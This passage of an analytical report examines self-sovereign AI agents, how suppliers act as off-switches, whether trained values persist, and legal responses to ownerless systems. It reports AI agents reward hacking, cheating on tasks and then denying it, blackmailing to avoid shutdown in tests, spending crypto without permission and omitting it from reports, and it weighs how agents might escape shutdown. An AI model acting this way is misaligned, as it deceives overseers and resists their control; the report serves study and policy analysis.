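Yet an agent with low costs doesn't need to earn much. Qu and colleagues report that some systems cost about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent that earned $200 a week at that cost would have $32 left for hosting and fees. The two figures come from different systems, and an agent that earns enough one week may not keep doing so, but they suggest that a modest agent could break even well before AI can replace most freelancers. At a dollar an hour, the $114,072 in the wallet of Spore.fun's survivor would pay for about 13 years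 of operation, if the money kept its value.

The freelance result is also out of date, since it comes from tests published in October 2025. The research group METR, cited by Allen and colleagues, found that the length of the tasks leading agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of acceleration. At that pace, agents in December 2026 could handle tasks about four times as long as they could in October 2025, which should let them do more paid work.

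Greater ability may still not produce a lasting profit. If many agents can do the same job, competition will push its price towards the cost of running them. Qu and colleagues expect this kind of competition to push down human freelancers' pay, and it would affect the agents' earnings too. They also point out that no comprehensive test measures an agent's income and costs together. Agents' earning ability has probably improved, but nobody has shown by how much, and none of these studies documents an agent that has supported itself for long by serving customers.

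### How suppliers now serve as off-switches

Most agents have no reliable stop switch of their own, but people can stop them by withdrawing something they need. Three of the builders Hu and colleagues interviewed made this point. One, a developer at a gaming studio, said that an agent whose logic ran entirely on a blockchain would be hard to stop without pausing the whole network, but that "most agents (will) collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access." An API, or application programming interface, lets one program use another, such as a company's language model. This is one developer's judgement, but it fits what the other studies found about how agents run.

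Spore.fun's agents needed Phala's machines to run, a launch site and the Solana blockchain to issue and trade their coins, and X to attract buyers. Losing the machines would have stopped an agent at once, while losing the X account would have stopped it more slowly by cutting off the attention that brought in money.

TEEs are a further dependency, because researchers have broken some of them and every one relies on its manufacturer.

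An agent that needs several different things is easy to stop if each has only one supplier, because any one of them can act alone. The position changes when suppliers become interchangeable. Suppose an agent needs *n* different things, each available from *m* suppliers, and each supplier independently refuses service with probability *q*. The agent stops if every supplier of any one thing refuses, which has probability

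$$P = 1 - (1 - q^m)^n.$$

For an agent that needs a model, a machine and a public account, the results are as follows.

| Chance that each supplier refuses | One supplier of each | Ten suppliers of each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 72% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.3% |

Real suppliers don't decide independently. A court order or a sanctions listing can make many of them refuse at once, and a few companies may provide the equipment behind many services that seem separate. Suppliers also have to know which customer is the agent before they can refuse it. Still, the calculation shows why a list of dependencies can give false comfort. Ten suppliers that would each refuse half the time offer much less protection than one such supplier.

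### Whether these dependencies will last

Of the things agents depend on, their reliance on particular model providers has weakened most clearly. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* reports that services such as Venice.ai sell the use of open-weight models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account, so an agent can already buy its own model access. The paper's agents that outlive their owners are speculative, but these services exist now. The sellers can still refuse service, though they may know little about whom they are serving.

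Other dependencies may be harder to escape. An agent that depends on publicity needs an audience, and large audiences are on platforms that can suspend it. An agent that sells its work needs customers who will pay an anonymous machine. Allen and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which models managed many of the steps needed to copy themselves to outside machines but failed to complete the process, partly because they struggled with identity checks. Those models are now old, so the tests don't show how far agents can get today.

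Allen and colleagues treat "unstoppable autonomous agents", systems that nobody can shut down, as a future risk. They write that someone could deploy one on purpose, perhaps maliciously, or that an agent built to provide a service could escape its restrictions and copy itself. They leave open for research which technical and institutional measures could detect and stop such an agent.

An agent can escape human control without being able to survive on its own. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* comments on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It calls the agents rogue but not truly sovereign. They did not copy their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or try to obtain replacement computing power. The commentary predicts that truly sovereign agents will appear sooner or later and that some will also be rogue. The incident is better evidence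 for the distinction between rogue and sovereign agents than for this prediction. The agents didn't try to survive a shutdown, so the incident shows little about how well such an attempt would work.

On Qu and colleagues' four-level scale, the agents in these studies are mostly at Level 1, where a human sponsor pays and can end the process, or approaching Level 2, where an agent covers its own costs. Spore.fun had one feature of Level 3, because its agents could create offspring, but none of the offspring lasted. Replication gave little protection because all the agents depended on the same type of host and income, so the same market could ruin every copy.

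The sceptical reading of this record is well supported for agents up to early 2026, because the public evidence rarely shows that software made the decisions, and people usually kept some way to intervene. It is less certain that this will continue. Qu and colleagues argue that cost and model quality will become smaller obstacles to self-sufficient agents, and that cloud companies and governments can influence how common such agents become but can't prevent them entirely. Their argument makes a few independent agents plausible, but it doesn't establish that those agents would last, since each would still have to find income and hosts while people tried to cut it off.

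*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes an agent's resistance to being overruled as inherited from the infrastructure it runs on. If this is right, an agent could become harder to stop without any change to its model, because more hosts accept anonymous payment, or easier to stop if hosts begin to check who their customers are. A convincing test of an agent's independence would therefore be to remove its main host, model supplier and source of income in turn, and see whether it recovers without human help. None of the agents in these studies has passed such a test.

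## Whether values trained into an AI model stay in place

An agent that lost its model supplier and recovered might well be running on a different model, and could behave differently even with the same written instructions. Sealing the original model inside a chip would prevent that change, but an unchanged model can still behave well in one situation and badly in another. Several experiments from 2026 measure how much its behavior can shift.

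### Fixed weights and fixed behaviour

A value specification is the written or trained statement of what a system should aim for and avoid. A smart contract's code is its specification, so the contract cannot depart from it. A language model usually has both a written document and trained weights, and the two may not match. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a document called *Claude's Constitution* in training and calls it the final authority on what the company wants Claude to be, but warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

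Sealed hardware can preserve both the weights and the agent's standing instructions. In symbols, a model draws its next action *y* from a probability distribution,

$$y \sim P_\theta(\,\cdot \mid c, m, x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, *c* for the standing instructions, *m* for memories and the results of tools, and *x* for the latest message. Sealing fixes $\theta$ and *c*, while *m* and *x* change with every task. A contract's result depends on its inputs too, but it accepts only a few kinds of call. A model accepts almost any text, so its developers can test only a small sample of what it may meet.

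In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) varied what AI agents saw of their teammates' work and measured how often they engaged in reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the shared record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

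The effect carried over to new tasks. When Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% of agents still cheated. A self-sovereign agent that keeps its memories for years and trades with other agents would meet many such examples. Outsiders planted the false belief about "Betty's token" in Spore.fun's agent by the same route, and locking the agent's weights would not have prevented it.

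### Training that carried over, and training that fixed only the test

Developers can't show a model every situation in advance, so they need training that carries over to situations unlike the examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of training. They started from a failure Anthropic had reported the year before, in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down.

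They mostly used two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose initial training came before that failure was published, so they could not have learned about the test from the publication. The main measure averaged a model's results across three fictional dilemmas, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4. A token is a word or part of a word.

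| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Refusals in dilemmas like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of correct conduct in nearly the same situation barely helped. Explaining the conduct helped much more, and so did the advice data, although it contained only conversations in which a user had the dilemma and the model took no action. The most important step in preparing that data was the final rewrite, in which Claude revised each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the rate rose to 19%.

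The last two rows look equally good, but on a broader automated audit the model trained on advice did best overall, while training on dilemmas like those in the test had not reduced misbehaviour. Anthropic saw the same pattern in a model it released, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model had been trained on artificial dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas. This makes it harder to certify an agent before sealing it, because a good score may mean only that the developer trained it on something close to the test.

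Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit survived a later round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. But that round used tasks meant to make the model less harmful, so it reinforced the earlier training. An agent that learned from its own earnings would be rewarded for making money instead, and the researchers say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating.

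Builders of crypto agents usually give them a new name and a vivid character. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, even after training on the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. If the effect of renaming is general, this practice alone could weaken some of the training that builders rely on, but the evidence comes from one model and a handful of names.

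### Disagreement over how far training generalizes

Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher, Lindsey (2026), was more pessimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which reports that after the obvious method failed, researchers found one that worked better by trying many datasets and checking each against tests it did not resemble.

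OpenAI got weaker results from a related method called midtraining, an extra stage between a model's initial training on general text and its final training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training one model on documents about misaligned AI. The model's behaviour got worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. Documents about aligned AI made no substantial difference in more realistic tests of chat and agent work. OpenAI and Anthropic used different models, documents and tests, so it is hard to say why their results differ. OpenAI calls its findings early and remains hopeful about other versions of midtraining.

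Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training in the final stage can still adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended character they were trained on earlier. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's point about contracts applies here too. People who read the same clause can fill its gaps differently, and a model's earlier training influences how it fills the gaps in its alignment examples.

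An auditor sees only samples of a model's behavior, and the results above suggest that those samples are most informative when they look nothing like the model's training.

### The same task on different models

Gray Swan, a security company, launched a public record of such samples, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on December 1, 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios and covering 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

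Some of the rates in the table come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
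| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Google DeepMind's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a developer's name is a poor guide to a model's honesty. InternetUA adds that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Builders who want an agent that no company can cut off have good reason to choose an open-weight model, but that choice may also make the agent less honest.

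Even the lowest rate adds up. If an agent cheats with probability *p* on each task, independently of the others, the chance that it cheats at least once in *n* tasks is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

At a rate of 0.8% per task, the chance of at least one failure reaches 55% after 100 tasks. Real work may involve fewer temptations than Gray Swan's scenarios, but an agent that runs for years will perform far more than 100 tasks.

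*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the software that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases.

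A founder who writes stricter rules for an AI model may reduce cheating without eliminating it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more under instructions meant to prevent it.

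### Replacing the model and keeping the charter

Suppose an organization has a charter that nobody can amend and an AI agent that carries it out. The organization then switches the agent from GPT-6.2 Astra to Gemini 3.8 Flash and keeps the same charter. If its work resembled Gray Swan's scenarios, the agent would cheat nearly eighty times as often. A strict charter might reduce the difference between the models, as Kouremetis' instructions did on average, but nobody could know by how much without testing the new model on the organization's own work.

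Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), based on 300,000 conversations, compares the values that different Claude models express, such as emotional warmth and rigour. Anthropic explains that it trained each model's character slightly differently. An organization that accepted each new version from the same supplier could therefore see its agent's priorities shift without anyone proposing a change.

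The DAO members who checked Uniswap's proposal compared its text with the function calls that would carry it out. When an AI model carries out a DAO's charter, the charter is like that text and the model is like the calls, so replacing the model effectively amends the charter, even if its text stays the same. Members who want stable values would have to vote on the replacement, or at least see how the old and new models handle the same difficult cases. They would also need to know exactly which weights are running, because people can retrain open models to remove their safeguards.

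Refusing all replacements is also unsafe, because a supplier may retire the old model, and an open-weight model that the organization keeps will fall behind the models its competitors and attackers use. An agent that chooses its own model may select for cheating without anyone intending it, if it picks whichever model earns the most for the least money and the cheating goes unnoticed.

### Two agents that handled money

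In June 2026, one of OpenAI's internal research models spent cryptocurrency that it had no permission to use. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) recounts the incident from OpenAI's report. The model's task was to update a trading app and run it on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum whose tokens have little real-world value. It needed tokens for fees, failed to get free ones, and found an account whose recovery phrase, which works like a password, was already public.

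OpenAI's logs show that the model considered whether it had permission and concluded that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It then finished the job and left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI worried that a model could "substitute its own judgment about likely harm for the account holder's permission". In terms of the off-switch game, the model was unsure and could have asked, but it acted anyway.

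The sum was trivial, and "robbed" is a strong word for it. The 91-day delay in discovering the incident is more troubling. OpenAI found it on September 25 during an audit of earlier runs, and has since restricted internet access in similar tests and expanded its monitoring.

In Anthropic's Project Vend, which began in 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money. Staff talked the model into discounts, and at one point it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Anthropic partly blamed the model's training as an assistant, which had made it too eager to please. Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025, in which newer models with better tools and stricter procedures did much better, although staff could still talk them into bad deals.

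Both agents had operators who could notice a problem and correct it. OpenAI had logs to audit and could change its safeguards, and Anthropic could replace the model and its tools. A self-sovereign agent with the same faults might have no one to notice or correct them. Its customers would see a finished task and a report that left out the spending.

### Sealing a model also prevents repair

Trained models are getting easier to repair. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. Each attempt trained the faulty model for about half an hour on one processor. The best methods significantly reduced the faults, also worked on tests the agents had not trained against, and beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to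 eight hours each. Researchers could already measure these faults, so the result is weaker evidence about faults nobody has noticed.

None of this helps a model that nobody may change. If someone had sealed Claude Sonnet 4 into an agent in 2025, the agent would still have the tendencies that produced the 22% rate in Anthropic's tests, even though its successors had lost most of them. Sealing can also make a fault harder to find. Lindsey reports growing concern that models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so Anthropic's team is working on methods to inspect a model's internal activity directly. A sealed chip hides that activity from outsiders. If the weights are public, researchers can study another copy, but they won't have the agent's private memories.

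The case for sealing is that whoever can repair a model can also corrupt it. How the two dangers compare depends partly on how long the agent is supposed to last. Suppose serious faults come to light at a rate of *f* a year, and each costs *D* a year for as long as it remains. Over *T* years, a sealed agent loses on average

$$\int_0^T fD\,(T-t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}fDT^2.$$

Suppose an agent that somebody can update has its faults repaired at once, but the person with the key abuses it at a rate of *a* a year and takes *L* each time. Its expected loss is *aLT*. Sealing is then the better choice only while

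$$T < \frac{2aL}{fD}.$$

If a sealed agent develops one fault a year, each costing $10,000 every year after that, and a keyholder who could repair them brings a 2% yearly chance of losing $1 million to abuse, sealing has the lower expected cost for up to four years. These numbers are invented, and real repairs take time and sometimes fail. A larger treasury or a less trustworthy keyholder would extend the limit. But unrepaired faults accumulate, so on these assumptions sealing suits a short-lived agent better than one meant to carry its founders' values for decades.

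A timelock on updates would make abuse of the key less likely to succeed, but someone would still have to hold the key. Whoever held it would control the agent, which its builders wanted to prevent.

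## Court cases and policy proposals for systems nobody controls

When nobody holds a key to a system, no court can order anyone to use one. Governments can still act against people connected to the system, including its founders, users, suppliers and, if it is a DAO, its voters. US authorities have acted against all of these groups since 2022. Their best-known target is Tornado Cash, the mixing service where an attacker deceived voters in 2023.

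### Sanctions against a program

Tornado Cash keeps coins in pools that each accept a fixed amount, such as 1 ether or 100 ether. A user deposits that amount and later withdraws it to a new address with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the user made one of the deposits but not which one. The more deposits a pool holds, the better it hides each user. The pool contracts are immutable, so even an attacker who took control of the project's governance in 2023 could not change them.

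On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said people had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes this as the first time the United States had sanctioned a smart contract of this kind. Circle and GitHub quickly withdrew their services. Circle froze the stablecoins at the listed addresses, and GitHub took down the project's code.

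Six users sued the Treasury and won on appeal in the Fifth Circuit's *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024). The sanctions relied on a statute that lets the president block property in which foreigners have an interest. The court held that OFAC had exceeded its authority under that statute, as Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency*. The court reasoned, as summarized in 600 Camp's *What is “property”?* (2024), that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody can own or control a contract that even its creators cannot change or remove. A lower court had compared the contracts to vending machines, which also make sales without a clerk. The appeals court answered that a vending machine has an owner, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025).

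The ruling was narrow. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* notes that the court distinguished immutable contracts from changeable ones and did not decide whether OFAC could have listed Tornado Cash as an organization. But the ruling gives founders a reason to give up their keys, because the government may be able to block a contract as property if they can still upgrade it, while this statute does not cover one they can no longer repair.

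The U.S. Department of the Treasury chose not to appeal. In its *Notice* (2025), it told the trial court that it had removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on March 21 and argued that this ended the case. The users wanted a judgment that would stop the government from listing Tornado Cash again, and the trial judge gave them one in April. The Treasury kept its sanctions on Roman Semenov, one of the developers, according to DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

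### How far use fell

The contracts ran throughout the sanctions, but far fewer people used them. Two studies differ on how much use fell and whether the money left.

| | Brownworth and colleagues | Cristodaro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Blockchains | Ethereum | Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon |
| Fall in transactions | About 72% | More than 90% within a month |
| Money in the Ethereum pools | Rose above its earlier level in all but the 100-ether pool | Fell by more than two-thirds within 18 months |
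| After the delisting | Published before it | Little or no recovery |

The second column comes from Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone's *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025), which reports an average of more than 3,800 deposits a week on Ethereum before the sanctions, but only 201,751 in total up to June 2025. These figures are inconsistent, because even if every deposit had come before August 2022, the average would have been about 1,500 a week. The higher figure probably describes a busy period, which would exaggerate the fall.

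The same counts cast doubt on the claim that the pools lost two-thirds of their money. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits leaves about 148,000 ether in the pools in June 2025. According to the paper, the pools earlier held more than 200,000 ether, so a two-thirds loss would have left around 70,000, and balances kept falling after that. The 100-ether pool held about 87% of what remained, so total holdings could have dropped even while the smaller pools grew, as Brownworth and colleagues found. Both studies support a large and lasting fall in use, but the evidence that depositors rushed to withdraw is much weaker.

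Brownworth and colleagues also measured who complied with the sanctions. Users reacted most strongly, followed by block builders (companies that choose which transactions go into each Ethereum block) and then the validators who propose the finished blocks. Some large builders began refusing Tornado Cash transactions only in August 2023, after the trial court had upheld the sanctions. After that, two builders produced more than half of the blocks that still included these transactions. Those blocks earned lower fees on average, so the researchers conclude that the builders who kept including the transactions were motivated by principle rather than money.

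A few holdouts are enough to keep a contract usable. Suppose builders responsible for a share *r* of all blocks refuse a transaction, and the rest accept it. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so the average wait is

$$\frac{12}{1-r} \text{ seconds}.$$

Refusal at this level works only when it is nearly unanimous. If 90% refuse, the user waits two minutes, and if 99% refuse, the user waits 20 minutes. Those delays inconvenience someone moving money privately but hardly hinder an AI agent paying a monthly hosting bill.

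In December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers can attack the cryptography behind Tornado Cash and similar privacy applications, and urged users to withdraw their money (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe. The immutability that defeated the sanctions in court also prevents anyone from patching the pools, so their users are in the same position as Liquity's depositors in 2025.

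### Prosecuting the founders

A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, one of the three founders, to more than five years in prison for money laundering in May 2024. American prosecutors charged the other two, Semenov and Roman Storm. In August 2025, a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and sanctions violations, so prosecutors could try those again. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

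Prosecutors argued that the founders had run a business around the pools, including the website most customers used, and had profited from it. They did not have to show that Storm could stop the pools. This approach is practical for the state because even founders who give up control of a contract usually keep doing something that keeps it useful.

Bitcoin Fog, an older mixing service, had an operator, but proving who it was was difficult. A US appeals court upheld Roman Sterlingov's conviction for running the service, finding the forensic evidence linking him to it reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. Tornado Cash's founders were known, but imprisoning them could not switch off the contracts.

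Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, call these difficulties an "accountability gap", when nobody can identify a responsible person, and an "incapacitation gap", when the responsible person cannot alter the system. They argue that either gap defeats ordinary regulation, which works by telling somebody what to do. Tornado Cash is their main example of the incapacitation gap.

They go too far in treating the prosecutions as having no effect. Punishing Pertsev didn't stop the code, but deterrence is mostly aimed at future developers, and nobody has measured how many projects were never launched as a result. The sanctions also reduced use a great deal without changing the code. A mixer is unusually vulnerable to losing users because it needs many of them to hide each one. Sanctions might barely affect an AI agent with three steady customers.

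### Ooki DAO and the liability of voters

Ooki DAO governed a protocol that let people bet on crypto prices with borrowed money. A company called bZeroX built the protocol and handed control of it to the DAO in 2021. One of the company's founders told members that the change would prepare the project for stricter regulation. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such trading in the United States, fined the company and its two founders $250,000 and sued the DAO.

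The CFTC defined the DAO as an unincorporated association of the token holders who had voted. It served the lawsuit through a help chat box on the DAO's website and a post in the members' forum. The judge later ordered the CFTC to serve the founders as well, since they held tokens. He also accepted that California law allowed the CFTC to sue such an association. Nobody came to court to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment that imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned the DAO from trading and ordered it to take down its website.

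This is a weak precedent because no defendant contested the CFTC's argument. It may also create a harmful incentive, since a member who had voted once belonged to the association, while a much larger holder who had never voted did not. Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, dissented partly because she thought this would discourage people from participating in governance. Turnout in DAOs is already low, and each honest voter who stays away makes a takeover cheaper. An anonymous attacker also has less to fear from a lawsuit than a delegate who votes under a real name.

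Larger investors may be liable too. In November 2024 a federal judge in California let a lawsuit against Lido DAO proceed on the theory that the DAO was a general partnership, whose partners could include the investment firms that helped run it. Partners are normally liable for all of a partnership's debts, even if their own share is small.

### DAO statutes and companies without members

Members can avoid much of this risk by registering their DAO. Wyoming has let DAOs register as limited liability companies since 2021, which protects members' own money from the DAO's creditors. The state requires a registered DAO to use smart contracts that can be changed, and a DAO that has taken no action for a year must dissolve. In 2024 the state created a second legal form for nonprofit associations with at least 100 members. Uniswap's voters adopted it in 2025, which gave their DAO a legal identity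 it can use to sign contracts.

To get limited liability in Wyoming, a DAO must keep somebody able to change its code, whereas under the *Van Loon* decision, founders who fear sanctions do best when nobody can. Wyoming cannot impose its rule on a DAO that never registers. Since token voters usually hold the power to upgrade, the statute also leaves DAOs open to capture through those votes.

Some legal scholars think ordinary company law already allows a business with no people in it. Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that an American limited liability company could commit itself to follow a program's decisions and then continue after its last human member had left. The program would not be a legal person, but it would control one that could own property and sue. Matthew Scherer and other critics reply that courts would probably not read the statutes this way, and no court has settled the point.

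In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki argued that memberless companies would be dangerous and would do best in crime, where having no human to arrest is an advantage. States compete for the fees that companies pay to register, companies can move their registration easily, and governments often do not know who controls them. A state that banned memberless companies might therefore lose them to another state. But registration also partly limits the danger, because an entity that registers anywhere acquires an address, a file and assets that a court can reach, none of which a self-sovereign agent with only a private key has.

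Hu and Rong discuss a newer version by Arbel, Salib and Goldstein, the "algorithmic corporation", which AIs would operate and humans would own. This would give victims somebody to sue, but Hu and Rong object that fining the owners would not stop an agent that runs an open-weight model on rented machines, and that the owners might take the blame for something they could not control. The objection is weaker if the owners launch the agent knowing this, since the prospect of a fine may persuade them to keep an off switch.

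### Who is responsible under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers, which are people or organizations. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. An AI agent cannot be either, because it is not a person.

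Whoever launches a self-sovereign agent would probably count as its provider. If that person is anonymous, the duties exist but no regulator can enforce them. If the person is known but has given up control, a regulator can still fine them but cannot get the agent corrected. The deployer is harder to identify, because the agent is meant to run under nobody's authority. A business that hired the agent for its own work might qualify, at least for that work. The company that trained the underlying model may have duties as a model provider. However, Hu and Rong point out that the Act's exemptions for open-source models assume an identifiable provider and do not address pseudonymous developers or agents that fund themselves.

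In *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong named four obstacles to regulating such agents: territory, technology, enforcement and accountability. The cases above suggest that some are stronger than others. Territory did not protect Pertsev or Storm, who lived in countries willing to prosecute them, but it can protect a network. Hu and Rong cite Bitcoin mining, which moved abroad after China banned it in 2021. Technology matters most when a sealed chip hides what an agent is doing, because investigators may be unable to establish that it broke a rule. Enforcement failed against Tornado Cash's contracts but largely succeeded against its users. Accountability fails completely only when whoever launched the agent stays anonymous, which is hard for people who want publicity for it or income from its token.

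### Duties attached to an agent's money

Qu and colleagues consider giving self-sovereign agents a limited legal personality, as companies have. Victims could then sue an agent, courts could fine it, and regulators could require it to carry insurance or post a bond. They reject full personhood because people could launch a harmful agent and avoid liability by blaming it. They prefer to attach duties to the agent's assets, which authorities could freeze or seize, and to keep liability for people who materially enable the agent or benefit from it, especially if they left out required safeguards.

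Existing institutions could do much of this. Courts already hear cases against property itself, such as a ship or the proceeds of a crime, when the owner is missing. Stablecoin issuers and exchanges freeze assets on request, and a court restrained the Arbitrum ether. Nobody has yet used these powers to make a self-sovereign agent compensate a victim.

The main weakness is that an agent can do more damage than it can pay for. If it holds assets *A*, causes harm *H*, and authorities seize the assets with probability *q*, victims recover on average

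$$q \times \min(A, H).$$

The surviving Spore.fun agent had $114,072 in its wallet. If it had caused $1 million of harm, that money would have covered only about 11% of the damage, even if it were certain to be seized. Compulsory insurance would cover more, and an insurer would have a reason to inspect the agent before insuring it and to require a way to stop it. But someone would have to make the agent buy the insurance, most obviously the hosts and exchanges it depends on.

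Liability for those who benefit also needs a limit. Treating all the many thousands of people who held Truth Terminal's token as the agent's operators would be unreasonable. A fairer rule would target people who launched the agent, promoted it for pay or took a regular share of its income. Qu and colleagues accept that legal risk will not deter everyone, since some people will launch agents out of ideology or malice.

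Token voting adds little risk here as long as courts decide who gets the seized money. It adds more if a council freezes the assets and a DAO then votes on where to send them, as at Arbitrum, because somebody could buy the votes.

### Registers of identity and reputation

Another approach requires agents to identify themselves in order to do business. Hu and Rong describe two draft standards for Ethereum. ERC-8004 sets up registers of agents' identities, reputations and checks on their work. ERC-8183 holds a customer's payment until an evaluator confirms that the agent has done the job, and it can block a job from starting if the agent's reputation is too low. In May 2026, neither standard was mature or widely used.

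Customers enforce such a register by refusing to hire unregistered agents, so no regulator has to enforce it and nobody has to find a human operator. It also works when an agent runs on sealed hardware, because an evaluator can judge the finished work without seeing how the agent produced it.

Hu and Rong say that the register makes unidentified action impossible, but this is true only inside the system. An unregistered agent can still accept ordinary payments from anyone willing to pay, and Hu and Rong concede that agents may move to more permissive networks. A good reputation may also be misleading. An agent could use a second account to hire and praise the first, and the evaluator might be a friend or a copy of the agent. The cheating OpenAI model that left its spending out of its final report would probably have passed a check that tested only whether the trading app worked.

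An identifier still helps investigators connect complaints about the same agent. The risk that token voting poses to the register depends on who can change the entries. If voters decide which evaluators count as trustworthy, an agent with a bad record could buy enough votes to add its own evaluators.

### Rules built into infrastructure

Hu and Rong generalize from these standards using the philosopher John Searle's distinction between rules that regulate something people already do, such as speed limits on driving, and rules that create the activity, such as the rules of chess. A driver who breaks the speed limit still gets there sooner, but a player who moves a bishop like a knight hasn't made a chess move. A blockchain can likewise treat a payment that breaks its rules as no payment, so the rule holds even if the agent making the payment doesn't understand it or fear a penalty.

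The state would then turn to the chip makers, blockchain software developers, and hardware certification bodies that build the infrastructure. They are few and easy to find. But this approach gives them a lot of power, and Hu and Rong set four conditions for using it fairly.

- **Legitimacy.** The people who set the rules need some authority to do so. In ordinary regulation, a legislature authorizes the building code that requires a fire exit. Ethereum's hasty 2016 poll on The DAO was a poor substitute.
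- **Contestability.** People must be able to challenge a rule and change it, for example through an upgrade, a fork or a clause that makes the rule expire.
- **Transparency.** The designers should explain in ordinary language what the rules do and what they trade off. Publishing the code is not enough.
- **Non-domination.** No designer, large token holder or network operator should be able to use the rules to exercise arbitrary power over others.

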